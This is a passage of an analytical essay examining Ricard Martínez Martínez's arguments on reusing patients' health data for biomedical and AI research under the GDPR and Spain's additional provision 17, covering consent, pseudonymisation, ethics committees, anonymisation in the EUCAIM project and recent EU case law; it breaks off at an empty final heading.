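# Ricard Martínez Martínez on AI, health data and biomedical research under the GDPR

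## Why does Martínez think data-protection law should help health research?

Ricard Martínez Martínez is a Spanish constitutional lawyer at the Universitat de València who studies the right to data protection, including the use of patients' records for research. Hospitals collect these records to treat people. Researchers want to use them to study disease, compare treatments, or train artificial intelligence (AI) that reads scans and predicts complications. Lawyers call this secondary use. In the European Union it falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Martínez holds that the GDPR permits such research, that the Spanish Constitution favours it, and that refusing to use the data does harm that lawyers tend to overlook.

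Martínez Martínez came to the subject through compliance work. His curriculum vitae dates his first data-protection post to 2002, when he took charge of the legal side of his university's databases. He ran the studies area of Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, from May 2007 to June 2011, and then presided over the country's professional privacy association until 2016. Since December 2016 he has directed a chair of privacy and digital transformation at València, which Microsoft has funded. The slides for his conference talk *Building governance for health data spaces and infrastructures* (Martínez Martinez, 2024) still included the company's name in the chair's title, but his byline at datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, does not. In 2021 the AEPD awarded a joint prize to HealthData 29, a legal guide and repository for sharing health data that he developed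 with Fundación 29 de Febrero, Microsoft España and the law firm Garrigues. A biography from VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, lists him as responsible for the ethical and legal side of CHAIMELEON and EUCAIM, two EU projects that gather cancer images for AI research.

Martínez sets out his position most fully in *Entornos de open data y Donantes de datos para la investigación* (Martínez Martínez, 2020), a proposal he sent to the Spanish Congress in June 2020, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. He asked for a common national model for research on public health records and a national plan of "data donors".

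### What the GDPR provides for research

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of special categories of personal data, including health data, unless an exception applies. One exception is the patient's explicit consent. Another, in Article 9(2)(j), covers processing that is necessary for scientific research. This processing must have a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and lay down specific safeguards. A hospital using this exception therefore needs a law that meets these conditions as well as a research purpose.

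Article 89's safeguards require researchers to use no more data than they need, and to use data that no longer identify anyone where these are enough to reach their result. The article's example is pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately under protection. Pseudonymised data remain personal data, because someone with the key can still identify the patient.

Article 5(1)(b) bars an organisation from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for, but presumes that scientific research under Article 89 is compatible. The change of purpose would therefore not normally stop a hospital from training a research model on chest scans it took for diagnosis. The hospital would still need consent or a law permitting the use, because the presumption does not lift Article 9's prohibition on processing health data.

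Martínez reads this presumption more strictly than his source on one point. He quotes a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, on reusing data from clinical trials. He concludes from it that, for now, nobody can reuse such data without consent. But in the passage he quotes, the board wrote that the presumption "should not be excluded, in all circumstances", so it may still apply in some cases.

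Martínez bases much of his case on three recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the regulation. Recital 33 states that researchers often cannot name every purpose when they collect data, and that people should be able to consent to areas of research. Recital 157 supports research that combines registries, because larger populations give more solid results on conditions such as cancer, cardiovascular disease and depression. Under Recital 159, "scientific research" should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, which would cover a good deal of medical AI. Recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but create no powers of their own. They are good evidence that the EU legislature wanted research with health data to happen, but weaker evidence of what a particular hospital may do.

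### Spain before 2018

According to Martínez Martínez, the older Spanish rules required researchers to have either anonymous data or the patient's consent, and both routes worked badly. Law 41/2002, on patient autonomy, accepted research as a legitimate use of the clinical record, but required the patient's identity to be kept separate from the clinical content unless the patient agreed otherwise.

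Patients consented to only one study with one stated aim, and hospitals could very rarely use the same data for anything else. This suited clinical trials, which have a limited number of participants and usually sit within one medical speciality, but it suits data analysis poorly, because a team searching millions of records for correlations may not know at the outset which question is worth asking. Martínez adds that Article 7 of the 1999 data-protection law required both a law authorising the use and the patient's consent. This overstates the difficulty, because for health data the article required either a law, on grounds of general interest, or express consent. In a 2018 report that Martínez quotes, the AEPD also describes the old regime as less strict than he does, with consent as the general rule and exceptions for anonymised data that an ethics committee had approved and for research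 related to the original study.

The other route was to use data that health services called "anonymised" but that, he writes, were in reality coded. He complains that the law had no specific regime for using coded data, although, as the AEPD noted in its 2018 report, the 2007 law on biomedical research already recognised such data and treated the coding as a safeguard. Hospitals usually released coded data to their own researchers, or to public projects run by universities and hospital foundations, while outsiders faced barriers. Martínez also disagrees with the regulators about what would make health data truly anonymous. The laws on transparency and on the reuse of public information did not solve the problem, because they gave no secure basis for open data in health.

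All this is Martínez's assessment as a practitioner. He gives no count of refused requests or abandoned studies, and he says only that the preventive approach, together with other factors, "may have" stalled research environments of this kind.

### The constitutional argument

Martínez starts from what research on health records can do. He asks whether it could predict when a chronic patient will get worse, so that the health service can prevent a hospital admission. He also asks which illnesses tend to follow a given diagnosis, and how drugs interact in patients who take many at once. He hopes that machines will link symptoms that mean little to a doctor who sees them one at a time. This research needs large volumes of good data, which Spain has because its regional health services digitised their records early.

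Martínez also notes that national constitutions and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protect scientific and technical creation as a fundamental right. He considers this too limited a starting point and adds Article 9.2 of the Spanish Constitution, which requires public authorities to promote the conditions that make freedom and equality real and effective, and to remove the obstacles to them. On this view, the state must make research possible, as well as leaving researchers alone.

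Martínez claims that data analysis is an "indispensable" tool for securing most fundamental rights and for running public policies. If so, an approach built on fear and prohibition limits the use of data for the common good, which the Constitution values, and an official who turns down a request to use data is not making a neutral choice. He draws the practical conclusion most clearly in his article for datos.gob.es (2024), where he calls for a shift from prohibition to risk management, which means identifying what could go wrong for patients and addressing it with legal and technical controls.

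The argument is weakest where it moves from the state's duty to promote research to a power to use someone's data without asking. Data protection is also a fundamental right, which the preamble to Spain's 2018 data-protection law, the LOPDGDD, grounds in Article 18.4 of the Constitution (BOE, *Ley Orgánica 3/2018, de 5 de diciembre, de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2018). A patient who objects could therefore invoke Article 9.2 of the Constitution too, because privacy is among the freedoms that the state must make effective. Article 9.2 sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. It can be used to press parliament to legislate for research, or to help a regulator choose between two defensible readings of a rule. But a hospital still needs consent or a statute to open its archive, as Article 9 of the GDPR also requires.

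Martínez mostly keeps within this limit. For research without consent, he relies on additional provision 17 of the LOPDGDD, which sets the Spanish conditions for using health data in research, and he asks Congress to develop it further. He also firmly defends consent. Spanish law on biomedical research excuses researchers from seeking consent when that would take unreasonable effort. He doubts that a modern health service can often rely on this exception, since it books appointments online and sends reminders to patients' phones, and he cites a figure of 85% for the share of Spain's population that was connected.

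His data-donor pilot follows from that. A doctor mentions the scheme during a visit and asks permission to send a link. The patient later watches a video, completes a form step by step and confirms with a PIN. The design separates the request from care so that people feel free to decline. Martínez thinks the method would give patients real control, spare hospitals the uncertainty about anonymisation, and make it easier to go back to a patient when a study finds a better treatment. His argument for it doesn't depend on the broad claim that data analysis is indispensable to most fundamental rights, and his examples, which come from medicine, support a narrower claim about health.

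### Location data in the pandemic

Martínez uses COVID-19 as his test case. Epidemiologists wanted to know how people moved, and phone location data could show them. He thought the law looked favourable. Additional provision 17 lets health authorities carry out scientific studies without consent when there is an exceptionally serious threat to public health, and a 1986 law on special health measures lets them take steps to control the sick. But the AEPD did not accept that these powers, combined with the GDPR's ground for protecting vital interests, could justify processing location data for epidemiology. According to Martínez, neither the AEPD nor the European Data Protection Board considered such processing viable. They found no legislation that defined it in advance, and they favoured anonymisation over any other solution.

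He offers this as an example of excessive caution, but his own remedy supports much of the regulators' case. He concludes that Spain lacks legislation on non-clinical data that matter for health research, and he asks Congress to look into the gap. If a statute is missing, a regulator who declines to proceed without one is doing its job. His stronger complaint is that the regulators treated anonymisation as the only acceptable solution.

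Ausín and Andreu Martínez (2020), in *Ética y protección de datos de salud en contexto de pandemia*, report that he elsewhere took the broader view that fighting an epidemic is itself a ground for processing data, because the community's vital interests are at stake. They agree that epidemic control can make it lawful to process health data, but they would allow the tracking of individual movements only if the data are anonymised, the person freely consents or a statute provides for an exceptional case. They argue that recording where each person goes amounts to permanent surveillance, whereas a contact-tracing app can use Bluetooth to register only that two phones were close. A United Nations report on the pandemic likewise asked states to show first that surveillance was necessary and proportionate, and then to have a law that explicitly provides for it and contains safeguards. By these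 standards, the proposal to Congress is easier to defend than the broader view.

### The regulation or its application?

Martínez is not always clear about what he blames for the barriers to research. In 2020 he placed them mainly in the older Spanish law and credited the GDPR and the LOPDGDD with removing them. In a 2024 article for datos.gob.es, he wrote that the GDPR framework itself had "operated as a barrier", but then put more of the blame on how institutions applied it. He said they chose strict enforcement and gave privacy priority, and then either left data unused or demanded anonymisation too complex to carry out. In 2026, describing EUCAIM for datos.gob.es, he called privacy protection "not an obstacle but a fundamental element" of responsible use.

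Martínez seems to accept the GDPR itself and object to how it is habitually applied. The 2024 article supports this reading, since several of the causes it lists lie inside the institutions. Staff who receive a seemingly endless list of GDPR obligations start to censor their own ideas. University teams keep data on small, poorly supervised systems, which raises the risk and the cost of every assessment. But how the GDPR is applied also depends partly on its text. Article 9(2)(j) leaves the legal basis for research largely to national law, so a country that legislates late or vaguely will have cautious hospitals even if its officials read the recitals well.

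The AEPD has also been less strict than Martínez's complaint suggests. In a 2018 report issued before the LOPDGDD, it accepted that a patient could consent to cancer research as a whole, or to something even broader. Martínez himself describes that report as more open to research.

### Research as a cover for trade

Itziar de Lecuona, a bioethicist at the University of Barcelona who has sat on the research ethics committee of the city's Hospital Clínic, worries about who profits from health data, a question Martínez's argument passes over quickly. In *Evaluación de los aspectos metodológicos, éticos, legales y sociales de proyectos*, de Lecuona (2018) wrote that the sponsor of a big-data project may want details that mean nothing to the lead researcher, and that the sponsor may be a bank, a phone company or a food manufacturer. Appeals to the common good then disguise the sale of personal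 data. *Aspectos éticos, legales y sociales del uso de la inteligencia artificial* (de Lecuona, 2020) extended the warning to biobanks, the public and private stores of donated tissue, where companies have sought exclusive access in return for money or publications in well-known journals. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada's chapter on the price of health data, *El valor y el precio de los datos personales de salud*, drew lessons against monetisation from two Catalan projects, VISC+ and PADRIS.

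In De Lecuona's pandemic example, unlike Martínez's, the project went ahead and the authorities were too lax. She faults the Spanish government for releasing its contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, without the required risk assessments, for the app's security flaws, and for withholding the contract papers on the ground that publishing them might harm the contractor's commercial interests.

She writes that leaving personal data unused when they could benefit people would be maleficent, a breach of the duty to do no harm, and she warns ethics committees against unjustified limits on scientific freedom. Her view is close to Martínez's point about the harm of refusing requests for data, but they disagree about how much suspicion such requests deserve.

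His texts contain a partial reply. The proposal suggests treating public hospitals' data as public property, alongside the patient's own rights over them. All third parties would then have an equal opportunity of access, on the same transparent terms and with conditions on each use. This fairly directly addresses the concern about a company that wants a monopoly. He also describes a "controlled data lake", in which researchers analyse the data where they are held and take away only the results. De Lecuona similarly wants hospitals to combine databases within their own perimeter. He says much less about money. His list of matters for the access rules includes legitimate purposes, prohibited uses and the platform's rights over results, but he does not specify the terms. In 2024 he welcomed the prospect of more companies asking for data, with products ranging from wellness to AI-assisted diagnosis.

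Under Recital 159, a privately funded project can still count as research, so its purpose has to be judged case by case. In Spain, research ethics committees do much of this work. De Lecuona reports that haste and complexity lead them to approve projects after a superficial look, and wants them to include data scientists. Martínez, writing for datos.gob.es six years later, found that questions of data protection and AI ethics overwhelmed the committees.

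## What does Spain's additional provision 17 allow, and how does he read it?

Additional provision 17 of the LOPDGDD, in force since December 2018, contains Spain's main rules on research with health data. Its first paragraph lists ten statutes on health care, insurance, disability and related matters, and brings the processing they regulate under the GDPR's exceptions for health data. Its second paragraph sets the conditions for research in letters (a) to (h). The LOPDGDD also amended Law 41/2002 on patient autonomy to exempt research under the second paragraph from the general rule that patients stay anonymous unless they agree otherwise.

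### The conditions, letter by letter

Letter (a) allows a patient or legal representative to consent to health research in general areas linked to a medical or research speciality (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2018). Someone can therefore agree to cancer research without knowing which studies will follow. The GDPR mentions this kind of broad consent only in a recital, so the Spanish statute gives it more legal force.

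Letter (b) lets health authorities, and public institutions responsible for public-health surveillance, carry out studies without consent in situations of exceptional relevance and seriousness. In *CNS 18/2019* (2019), Catalonia's regulator, the Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos, reads this as covering only research under the 2011 public-health law, though private partners may take part.

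Under letter (c), researchers may reuse the data of people who have already consented to one study, in areas related to that study, if a research ethics committee first gives a favourable report. The organisation responsible must publish the information that the GDPR requires, such as who is using the data and why, in an easily accessible place on its website. It must also send an electronic notice to the people affected. A mental-health association asked the Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos whether it could publish the information on a submenu page. The authority said it could, provided that patients can easily find the notice and see who is responsible. The notice must stay up for as long as the reuse lasts.

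Letter (d) makes it lawful to use pseudonymised data for health research, on several conditions. The people who code the data and keep the key must be technically and functionally separate from the research team. The researchers must expressly promise to maintain confidentiality and not to re-identify anyone. Specific security measures must guard against re-identification and access by outsiders. Re-identification at source is allowed if the research reveals a real and specific danger to someone's health or safety or a serious threat to their rights, or if proper healthcare requires it.

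Letter (e) allows exceptions to some patients' rights, for example when a patient requests access directly from a team that holds only coded data. Letter (f) requires an impact assessment in the high-risk cases covered by GDPR Article 35, and the assessment must specifically address the risk of re-identification. The research must also meet quality standards and, where relevant, international guidelines on good clinical practice.

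Letter (g) requires a prior report from an ethics committee for every use of pseudonymised data. If there is no committee, the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on compliance and monitors it, provides the report. If there is no officer either, a qualified expert does. Unlike letter (c), letter (g) does not use the word "favourable". Letter (h) gave ethics committees one year to take on a data protection officer or another GDPR expert.

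The provision's scope was unclear because parts of letters (d), (f) and (g) refer to research in "public health". The association asked whether the safeguards bound only public bodies. The Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos answered that they apply to all health research, public or private, because a narrower reading would leave them with almost no content.

### An example: ten years of scans

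Suppose a public hospital wants to train a model to detect tumours, using scans it took for diagnosis over the past ten years.

If the hospital relies on consent, it must ask each patient for explicit permission, which can cover cancer imaging as a whole. This is easy enough for new patients. For the archive, staff would have to trace thousands of people, some of whom have moved or died, and those who reply may differ medically from those who do not. The hospital must also be able to act when a patient withdraws consent. In the 2024 talk, Martínez Martínez added that it should track versions of the dataset so that it knows whose data each one contains. He called separate consent for every use technologically feasible but "emotionally impossible", because people tire of clicking. Broad consent reduces the number of requests, but the hospital still has to reach former patients.

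Letter (c), the rule on related reuse, is of limited use because it requires consent to an initial study, which a patient who came in for a diagnostic scan has usually not given. The hospital could use it for people who had joined, say, an earlier study of lung-cancer imaging, but would need the committee's favourable report, the web notice and the electronic notification. A transitional rule in the LOPDGDD extends the option to data that researchers collected with consent before the law took effect, which matters for the older scans.

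Pseudonymisation is the remaining option for most of the archive. The hospital first carries out the impact assessment and asks the ethics committee for its report. A unit outside the research team, perhaps in the IT department, then replaces names and record numbers with codes and stores the key securely. The researchers sign their undertakings and work only with the coded scans. If the model flags a tumour that the original radiologist missed, the team reports the code, and the unit with the key identifies the patient so that a doctor can call the patient in. Unlike researchers who use the exception in the biomedical research law, the hospital does not have to show that asking for consent would take unreasonable effort.

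### Does letter (d) replace consent?

Under letter (d), the use of pseudonymised data is lawful, but the provision doesn't mention consent or specify any other legal basis. A Catalan health centre asked about this within months of the law taking effect. The Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos replied in *Dictamen en relación con la consulta de un centro sanitario* (2019), concluding in two steps that consent is not essential.

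Under the GDPR, processing health data requires both an exception to the ban in Article 9 and a legal basis from Article 6. The research exception meets the first requirement, and provision 17 is the national law that this exception calls for. In *Valoración nueva LOPD*, SESPAS, the Spanish public-health society, also treats the provision as the development of that exception. For the legal basis, the Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos pointed to a task in the public interest or to legitimate interests. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their functions, so the public hospital in the example would need to point to a research task that the law gives it. A private company could rely on its legitimate interests if the patients' interests did not outweigh them.

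On this view, letter (d) permits research without consent, but a hospital that relies on it must also identify a legal basis under Article 6. Martínez Martínez wrote in 2020 that the Spanish framework satisfies Articles 6, 9 and 89, but he did not explain which Article 6 basis a hospital should use. He reaches the same conclusion as the regulator, but the regulator's reasoning is more useful to someone filling in the paperwork.

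Although letter (d) already allows research without consent, letters (b) and (c) still matter when researchers need to know who the patients are, because neither requires coded data. It is less clear that letter (d) meets the GDPR's requirement that a national research law be proportionate to its aim, since it applies the same basic conditions to a small study of fractures and to a national database of psychiatric records. The impact assessment and the ethics report can adjust the safeguards to each case, but the courts must decide whether that is enough, since the Catalan opinions are advisory.

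### Three routes, and a law ahead of Europe?

Martínez Martínez finds three lawful ways to use health data in research: personal data with consent, anonymised data, and pseudonymised data under provision 17's conditions. His list is more a practical summary than an outline of the provision. Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so hospitals did not need provision 17 to use them. He discusses related reuse and public-health emergencies elsewhere in the proposal but leaves them off the list.

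He also argues that the LOPDGDD ended the old requirement of a statute plus consent, at least for research, and this reading follows the text of Article 9 closely. The article lists the data for which consent alone is not enough, such as ideology, religion and ethnic origin, and the list does not include health. It requires a statute for several other uses of health data but does not mention the research exception.

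In his 2024 article for datos.gob.es, he praised the provision more strongly than before, saying that it precisely defined the grounds for processing and calling it "five years ahead of the EHDS". He wrote that virtually no other country had regulated the use of pseudonymised data without consent, or broad consent on the Spanish model. The claim of precision is hard to accept, since a health centre had to ask its regulator whether letter (d) required consent. He had himself asked Congress in 2020 to develop the provision further.

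The comparison with other countries is also overstated. Spain was early, and its statutory broad consent may well be unusual, but it was far from alone in allowing research without consent. France's regulator, the CNIL, issued its reference methodology MR-004 in 2018, some months before the Spanish law. It lets researchers reuse coded health data without consent for studies in the public interest, provided that patients are informed and can object. Finland passed its Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data in 2019, a few months after the Spanish law. It lets researchers with a permit, usually from a dedicated authority called Findata, obtain health records without consent and analyse them in a secure environment.

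Finland's system is also closer in design to the European Health Data Space. Provision 17 sets out what a hospital may do with its data, but it creates no permit authority and no duty to share. Míriam Méndez, who heads research and innovation at the health data protection office of the Catalan foundation TIC Salut Social, makes a similar distinction in Biocat's *The challenges of the future European Health Data Space (EHDS)*, saying that current law already contains the principles for secondary use and that the EHDS will add the structures. Martínez's claim holds for the principles.

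### Data from clinical trials

He inferred from Opinion 3/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that any reuse of clinical trial data needed consent, which was more cautious than the law required.

The inference has some basis, because Article 28(2) of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation provides for sponsors to ask participants, when they join a trial, for permission to use their data for science outside the trial protocol. But in the passage that Martínez Martínez reproduces, the EDPB leaves the presumption of compatibility open and distinguishes this permission from consent as a legal basis under the GDPR. A sponsor might therefore have to follow the trial regulation's consent rule while relying on a different GDPR basis for the research.

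The Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same opinion. It noted the EDPB's concern that trial participants who are ill, poor or dependent on an institution may not be able to consent freely, and cited the opinion to show that research can rest on grounds other than consent. In its second opinion that day, it also said that provision 17 covers clinical trials, alongside the special rules for them.

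### What the EDPB's 2026 draft adds

The EDPB returned to these questions in *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it adopted on 15 April 2026 as a draft for public consultation. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026) gives 25 June as the closing date for comments.

The draft confirms the presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose, and adds that an organisation can often keep its original legal basis. According to apd.cat's *Europe sets after six years how to reuse health data*, the draft makes it possible to reuse clinical-trial data to study other diseases, so little of Martínez's 2020 inference still holds.

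The EDPB also accepts broad consent, but asks for extra safeguards to make up for the less specific purpose, and letter (a) specifies none. An alternative is "dynamic" consent, in which patients decide on each project once its aims are known. For research without consent, private bodies can rely on the public interest under the draft if a law covers their activities, and commercial research can be a legitimate interest. Patients may object, but an organisation can refuse if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. This is consistent with the Catalan reading of letter (d) but does not confirm it, because the draft does not address how national laws apply.

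The definition of research may be the most important part of the draft for the hospital's tumour model. The draft lists six factors. A project that meets them all is presumed to be scientific research, and any other project must justify the label. Martínez (2026), in *Contribution to Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data*, objects that the factors describe university research, with external review, formal academic qualifications, an independent team and a contribution to general knowledge. A start-up or an industrial laboratory may do real science without meeting them all, and he expects some to forgo the research rules rather than argue that they qualify. He asks the EDPB to state more clearly that a project does not have to meet every factor to count as research.

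The request is reasonable, and the draft already allows for it. But some test is needed if de Lecuona is right that commercial projects can be presented as research for the common good. A hospital and university that plan to publish how well their model performs should pass it easily, while a company adjusting the same model for sale would have to explain more.

Martínez welcomes the presumption of compatibility, but his other main complaint is that the draft expects researchers to foresee future uses, data categories and storage periods too exactly. He argues that in machine learning, a dataset's value may lie in hypotheses that nobody had when it was collected, including ones from other disciplines. He proposes strong access controls and periodic reviews of whether the data are still necessary. He would allow broader reuse than letter (c), one of the rules he admires, which limits reuse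 to areas related to the first study. Letter (d) has no such limit, which helps explain why pseudonymisation matters so much to him.

### Ethics committees

Provision 17 gives research ethics committees a good deal of work. Many are used to judging clinical trials, where the main risk is physical harm to participants. In the hospital example, they would have to judge whether someone could re-identify a patient from a coded scan, and whether the model might miss more tumours in some groups than in others. In a 2024 article for datos.gob.es, Martínez complained that such questions exceed the committees' habits and knowledge and bring their procedures to a halt. He also criticised access procedures that are still designed for case studies or clinical trials.

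His remedy is to retrain the committees. In datos.gob.es (2026) he wrote that they should learn which secondary uses the EHDS permits, how the EU's AI Regulation applies, and how to use ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI. In 2024 he had proposed focusing advanced training on project managers and on technical and legal support staff.

He also wants data protection officers to give "non-binary" advice, which goes beyond yes or no, and not to pass all the responsibility to the research team. Rather than refuse the use of the scans because they are sensitive, an officer might suggest removing certain data, keeping the scans on the hospital's servers and letting the researchers take away only the trained model, once someone has checked that it does not reveal patient data.

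The evidence for this remedy is thin. Martínez gives no figures for delays or refusals, and no example of a committee that improved after training. De Lecuona's account from inside the system supports his view that committees lack expertise, but the problem she describes is hasty approval. If both are right, better training might make some decisions slower.

Letter (h) offers a partial test, because committees should have had a data-protection expert since December 2019. More than four years later, Martínez still found them overwhelmed. Perhaps some never appointed an expert, or perhaps one expert cannot make up for the other members' lack of knowledge about AI. If the second explanation is right, de Lecuona's proposal to add data scientists usefully complements his. Giving data protection officers a more active role, as he proposes, also raises a problem of independence. Article 38 of the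 GDPR bars organisations from giving these officers tasks that create a conflict of interests, but in a centre without an ethics committee, the officer who helped researchers design a project could also write the prior report on it.

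## When are health data anonymous enough to train AI?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If a hospital could make its scans anonymous, a team in another country could train a model on them without asking patients for consent or meeting Spain's conditions for pseudonymised data. Martínez and the regulators disagree about when scans count as anonymous. He thinks data can be anonymous inside a closed system even if an expert with an unrestricted copy could identify someone.

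### Who might identify the patient?

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, data are personal if the organisation that holds them, or another person, could identify someone by means they are reasonably likely to use. These means include singling out (isolating one person's record in a dataset, with or without a name). Assessing which means are reasonably likely to be used requires considering the cost and time of identifying someone, the technology available now and how it is developing.

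The recital doesn't specify who counts as "another person". In April 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the EDPB later replaced, strictly interpreted the similar test in the older data-protection directive. In its Opinion 05/2014 on anonymisation techniques, it asked organisations to check whether anyone could still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. It also considered a patient-level dataset to be personal data for as long as the organisation keeps the original records. Hospitals have to keep clinical records to treat people, so on this reading they could hardly ever release such a dataset as anonymous.

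Martínez Martínez (2020), in *Entornos de open data y Donantes de datos*, objects that under this standard, data remain personal if anyone in the world has the technical ability to re-identify a patient, such as a brilliant statistician at MIT. This would apply even if a hospital used the data in one specific study, under full legal and computer security, and no outsider could reach them. In his view, the Opinion fails to distinguish this closed system from open publication, where anyone can download a copy and keep trying to re-identify patients. He says this is why lawyers usually advise Spain's regional health services against sharing anonymised data with outsiders.

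He also concedes that the Working Party counted security as an additional safeguard and recommended considering any measures that restrict access to a database. The regulators therefore accept that access controls lower the risk, but Martínez thinks these controls can also help make the data anonymous. Recital 26 gives him some support, because what people are "reasonably likely" to do depends on what they can access. But the recital also requires considering advances in technology, and an archive of scans may last for decades.

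### From the data lake to the secure environment

In 2020 Martínez Martínez proposed a "controlled data lake", in which researchers choose the parameters of an analysis and software runs it on the source data. The operator can let outside software read the data directly or put an intermediary program in between. Contracts forbid re-identification, and the system records what users do and limits them to the agreed purposes. At that stage he did not rely on the closed system to make data anonymous. The lake could hold data with consent, data pseudonymised under provision 17, or data that had undergone "irreversible" anonymisation, which is close to the regulators' standard.

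He went further in the 2024 talk, where Martínez Martinez called the regulators' conception of anonymisation unsustainable and incompatible with secure processing environments. These are closed computing systems in which only named, approved people can work, each under their own identity and only with the data their permit covers. The EHDS regulation requires the operator to keep access logs for at least a year. He argued that robust anonymisation, together with logging and techniques such as the following three, is adequate:

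- Differential privacy adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about whether any one patient was in the data.
- Multi-party computation lets several hospitals calculate a joint result, such as a total number of cases, without showing each other their figures.
- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result that only the holder of the key can read.

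Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption hide the data during the calculation, but the result can still identify a patient. Differential privacy limits what the result reveals, and the operator chooses how strict that limit is by setting a number, ε. Under the basic definition, adding or removing one patient can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, which is strong protection, but about 148 at ε = 5. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes a model less accurate, especially for small groups of patients. Martínez gives no values for ε in the talk, so his claim that such measures are enough is hard to assess.

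In the talk, Martínez Martínez also warns about federated processing, which protects privacy by keeping the data at each hospital. To train a model this way, each hospital, or node, trains it on its own scans and sends the updated model settings to a central server, which combines them. He points out that if one or more nodes fail, the training data become smaller and less diverse, which may bias the model or make it harder to explain. For example, if the only children's hospital in a network goes offline, the model may do worse on children, and its average score may not show it.

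### EUCAIM and "de facto" anonymisation

Martínez Martínez has put these ideas into practice in EUCAIM. It builds on earlier projects such as CHAIMELEON, which, according to *Documenting the de-identification process of clinical and imaging data*, set out to build a repository of images and clinical data on lung, breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Martínez Martínez, de Marco and colleagues (2026), in *Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing*, report that EUCAIM had 83 datasets covering 106,968 people, with more than 10 million images, and 203 registered users from 16 countries.

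Martínez Martínez (2025), in *EUCAIM's Legal Handbook for Data Protection Officers and Legal teams*, explains that a hospital can join by transferring a dataset to a EUCAIM repository or by keeping it and running a federated node. In both cases the hospital anonymises the data itself. Staff remove names and other direct identifiers, shift or generalise dates, strip the technical information that scanners write into each file, and remove the face from scans that show it.

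These steps make the data less useful to researchers. In a workshop presentation, Kondylakis said that CHAIMELEON first pseudonymised data in a way that kept full dates. Full dates help researchers follow a tumour over time, but they also help someone match a scan to a known hospital visit. AuntMinnieEurope's *Making data speak the same language* reports that speakers at a conference used the term "anonymization wall" for the point where privacy requirements leave data scientifically useless. EUCAIM responds by removing somewhat less from the data and controlling more tightly what users can do with them.

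The hospital then has to link the scans to clinical data such as diagnoses and treatments. It does this by hashing each patient's identifier, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to convert back. The same identifier always gives the same string, so records about one patient still match, while EUCAIM and its users never see the original. However, anyone who knows the hashing method and the format of the record numbers can hash every possible number and compare the results. A secret key prevents this, but Martínez Martínez and colleagues do not specify whether EUCAIM uses one. The Working Party classed hashing as pseudonymisation.

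Software then estimates the risk of re-identification, both at the hospital and before the dataset joins the platform. EUCAIM can reject a dataset that fails, or decide that pseudonymisation is enough for controlled use in the secure environment. Under the Martínez Martínez handbook, hospitals must supply evidence of how they anonymised the data, and the platform checks it. If the evidence is missing, EUCAIM can suspend or revoke permission. The consortium must approve pseudonymised datasets case by case.

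Researchers apply to a Data Access Committee. Their institution accepts the platform's terms, and each user signs two commitments, one to follow the security rules and one never to try to re-identify anyone. Researchers work in an isolated environment that logs their actions and prevents them from exporting the data, and someone checks their results before release.

Martínez Martínez and colleagues call the result "de facto" anonymisation. They accept that absolute anonymisation may be impossible, but argue that these measures together make re-identification effectively impossible for anyone working inside the environment. An attacker would have to make a disproportionate effort, breach the security and break the law. They attribute the "disproportionate effort" standard to recital 26, but the phrase does not appear there. It comes from the EU Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in Breyer, a case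 about IP addresses. The Court also counted a legal ban on identification as a reason to treat the risk as insignificant.

The paper describes a design and reports no measured risk. It gives no re-identification rate, no threshold for accepting a dataset and no count of rejected datasets. Its main text does not list any of the three privacy techniques from the 2024 talk among the platform's safeguards. The authors admit that not all the relevant regulators have endorsed the model and that some doubt any claim to have anonymised medical images. Their fallback is that EUCAIM follows the EHDS rules for using pseudonymised data without consent.

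The handbook is more definite than the paper, telling prospective users that EUCAIM generally provides anonymised data and that the GDPR therefore does not apply. It adds that GDPR duties can return depending on the purpose, for instance if a team applies its results to individual patients.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court's ruling of 4 September 2025 in EDPS v SRB (C-413/23 P) supports much of Martínez's objection. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte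 would receive their data.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If the coding and other measures prevent a recipient from identifying people by any means it is reasonably likely to use, the data may not be personal for that recipient. This is hard to reconcile with a test based on what the MIT statistician could do. But the Court also held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them. The SRB had the key, so it had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

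On this reasoning, a EUCAIM scan could be anonymous for a researcher in the secure environment but personal data for the hospital that supplied it. The hospital can identify the patient without a key by comparing the image with its own archive. It therefore still needs a legal basis for preparing and sharing the scans, and must still tell patients who will receive their data. The handbook partly reflects this by asking each hospital to show that it collected the data lawfully and has a legal ground for sharing them.

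The ruling does not establish that EUCAIM's data are anonymous for its users, because that is a question of fact about each dataset and each user. A hospital that both supplies scans and uses the platform might recognise its own patients, and data that are anonymous for one recipient can become personal again when they reach someone better able to identify the patients. Lawyers have not settled how the ruling applies to health data, and CPDP's *From pseudonymisation to synthesis* announced a moot court on the question.

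### The Digital Omnibus

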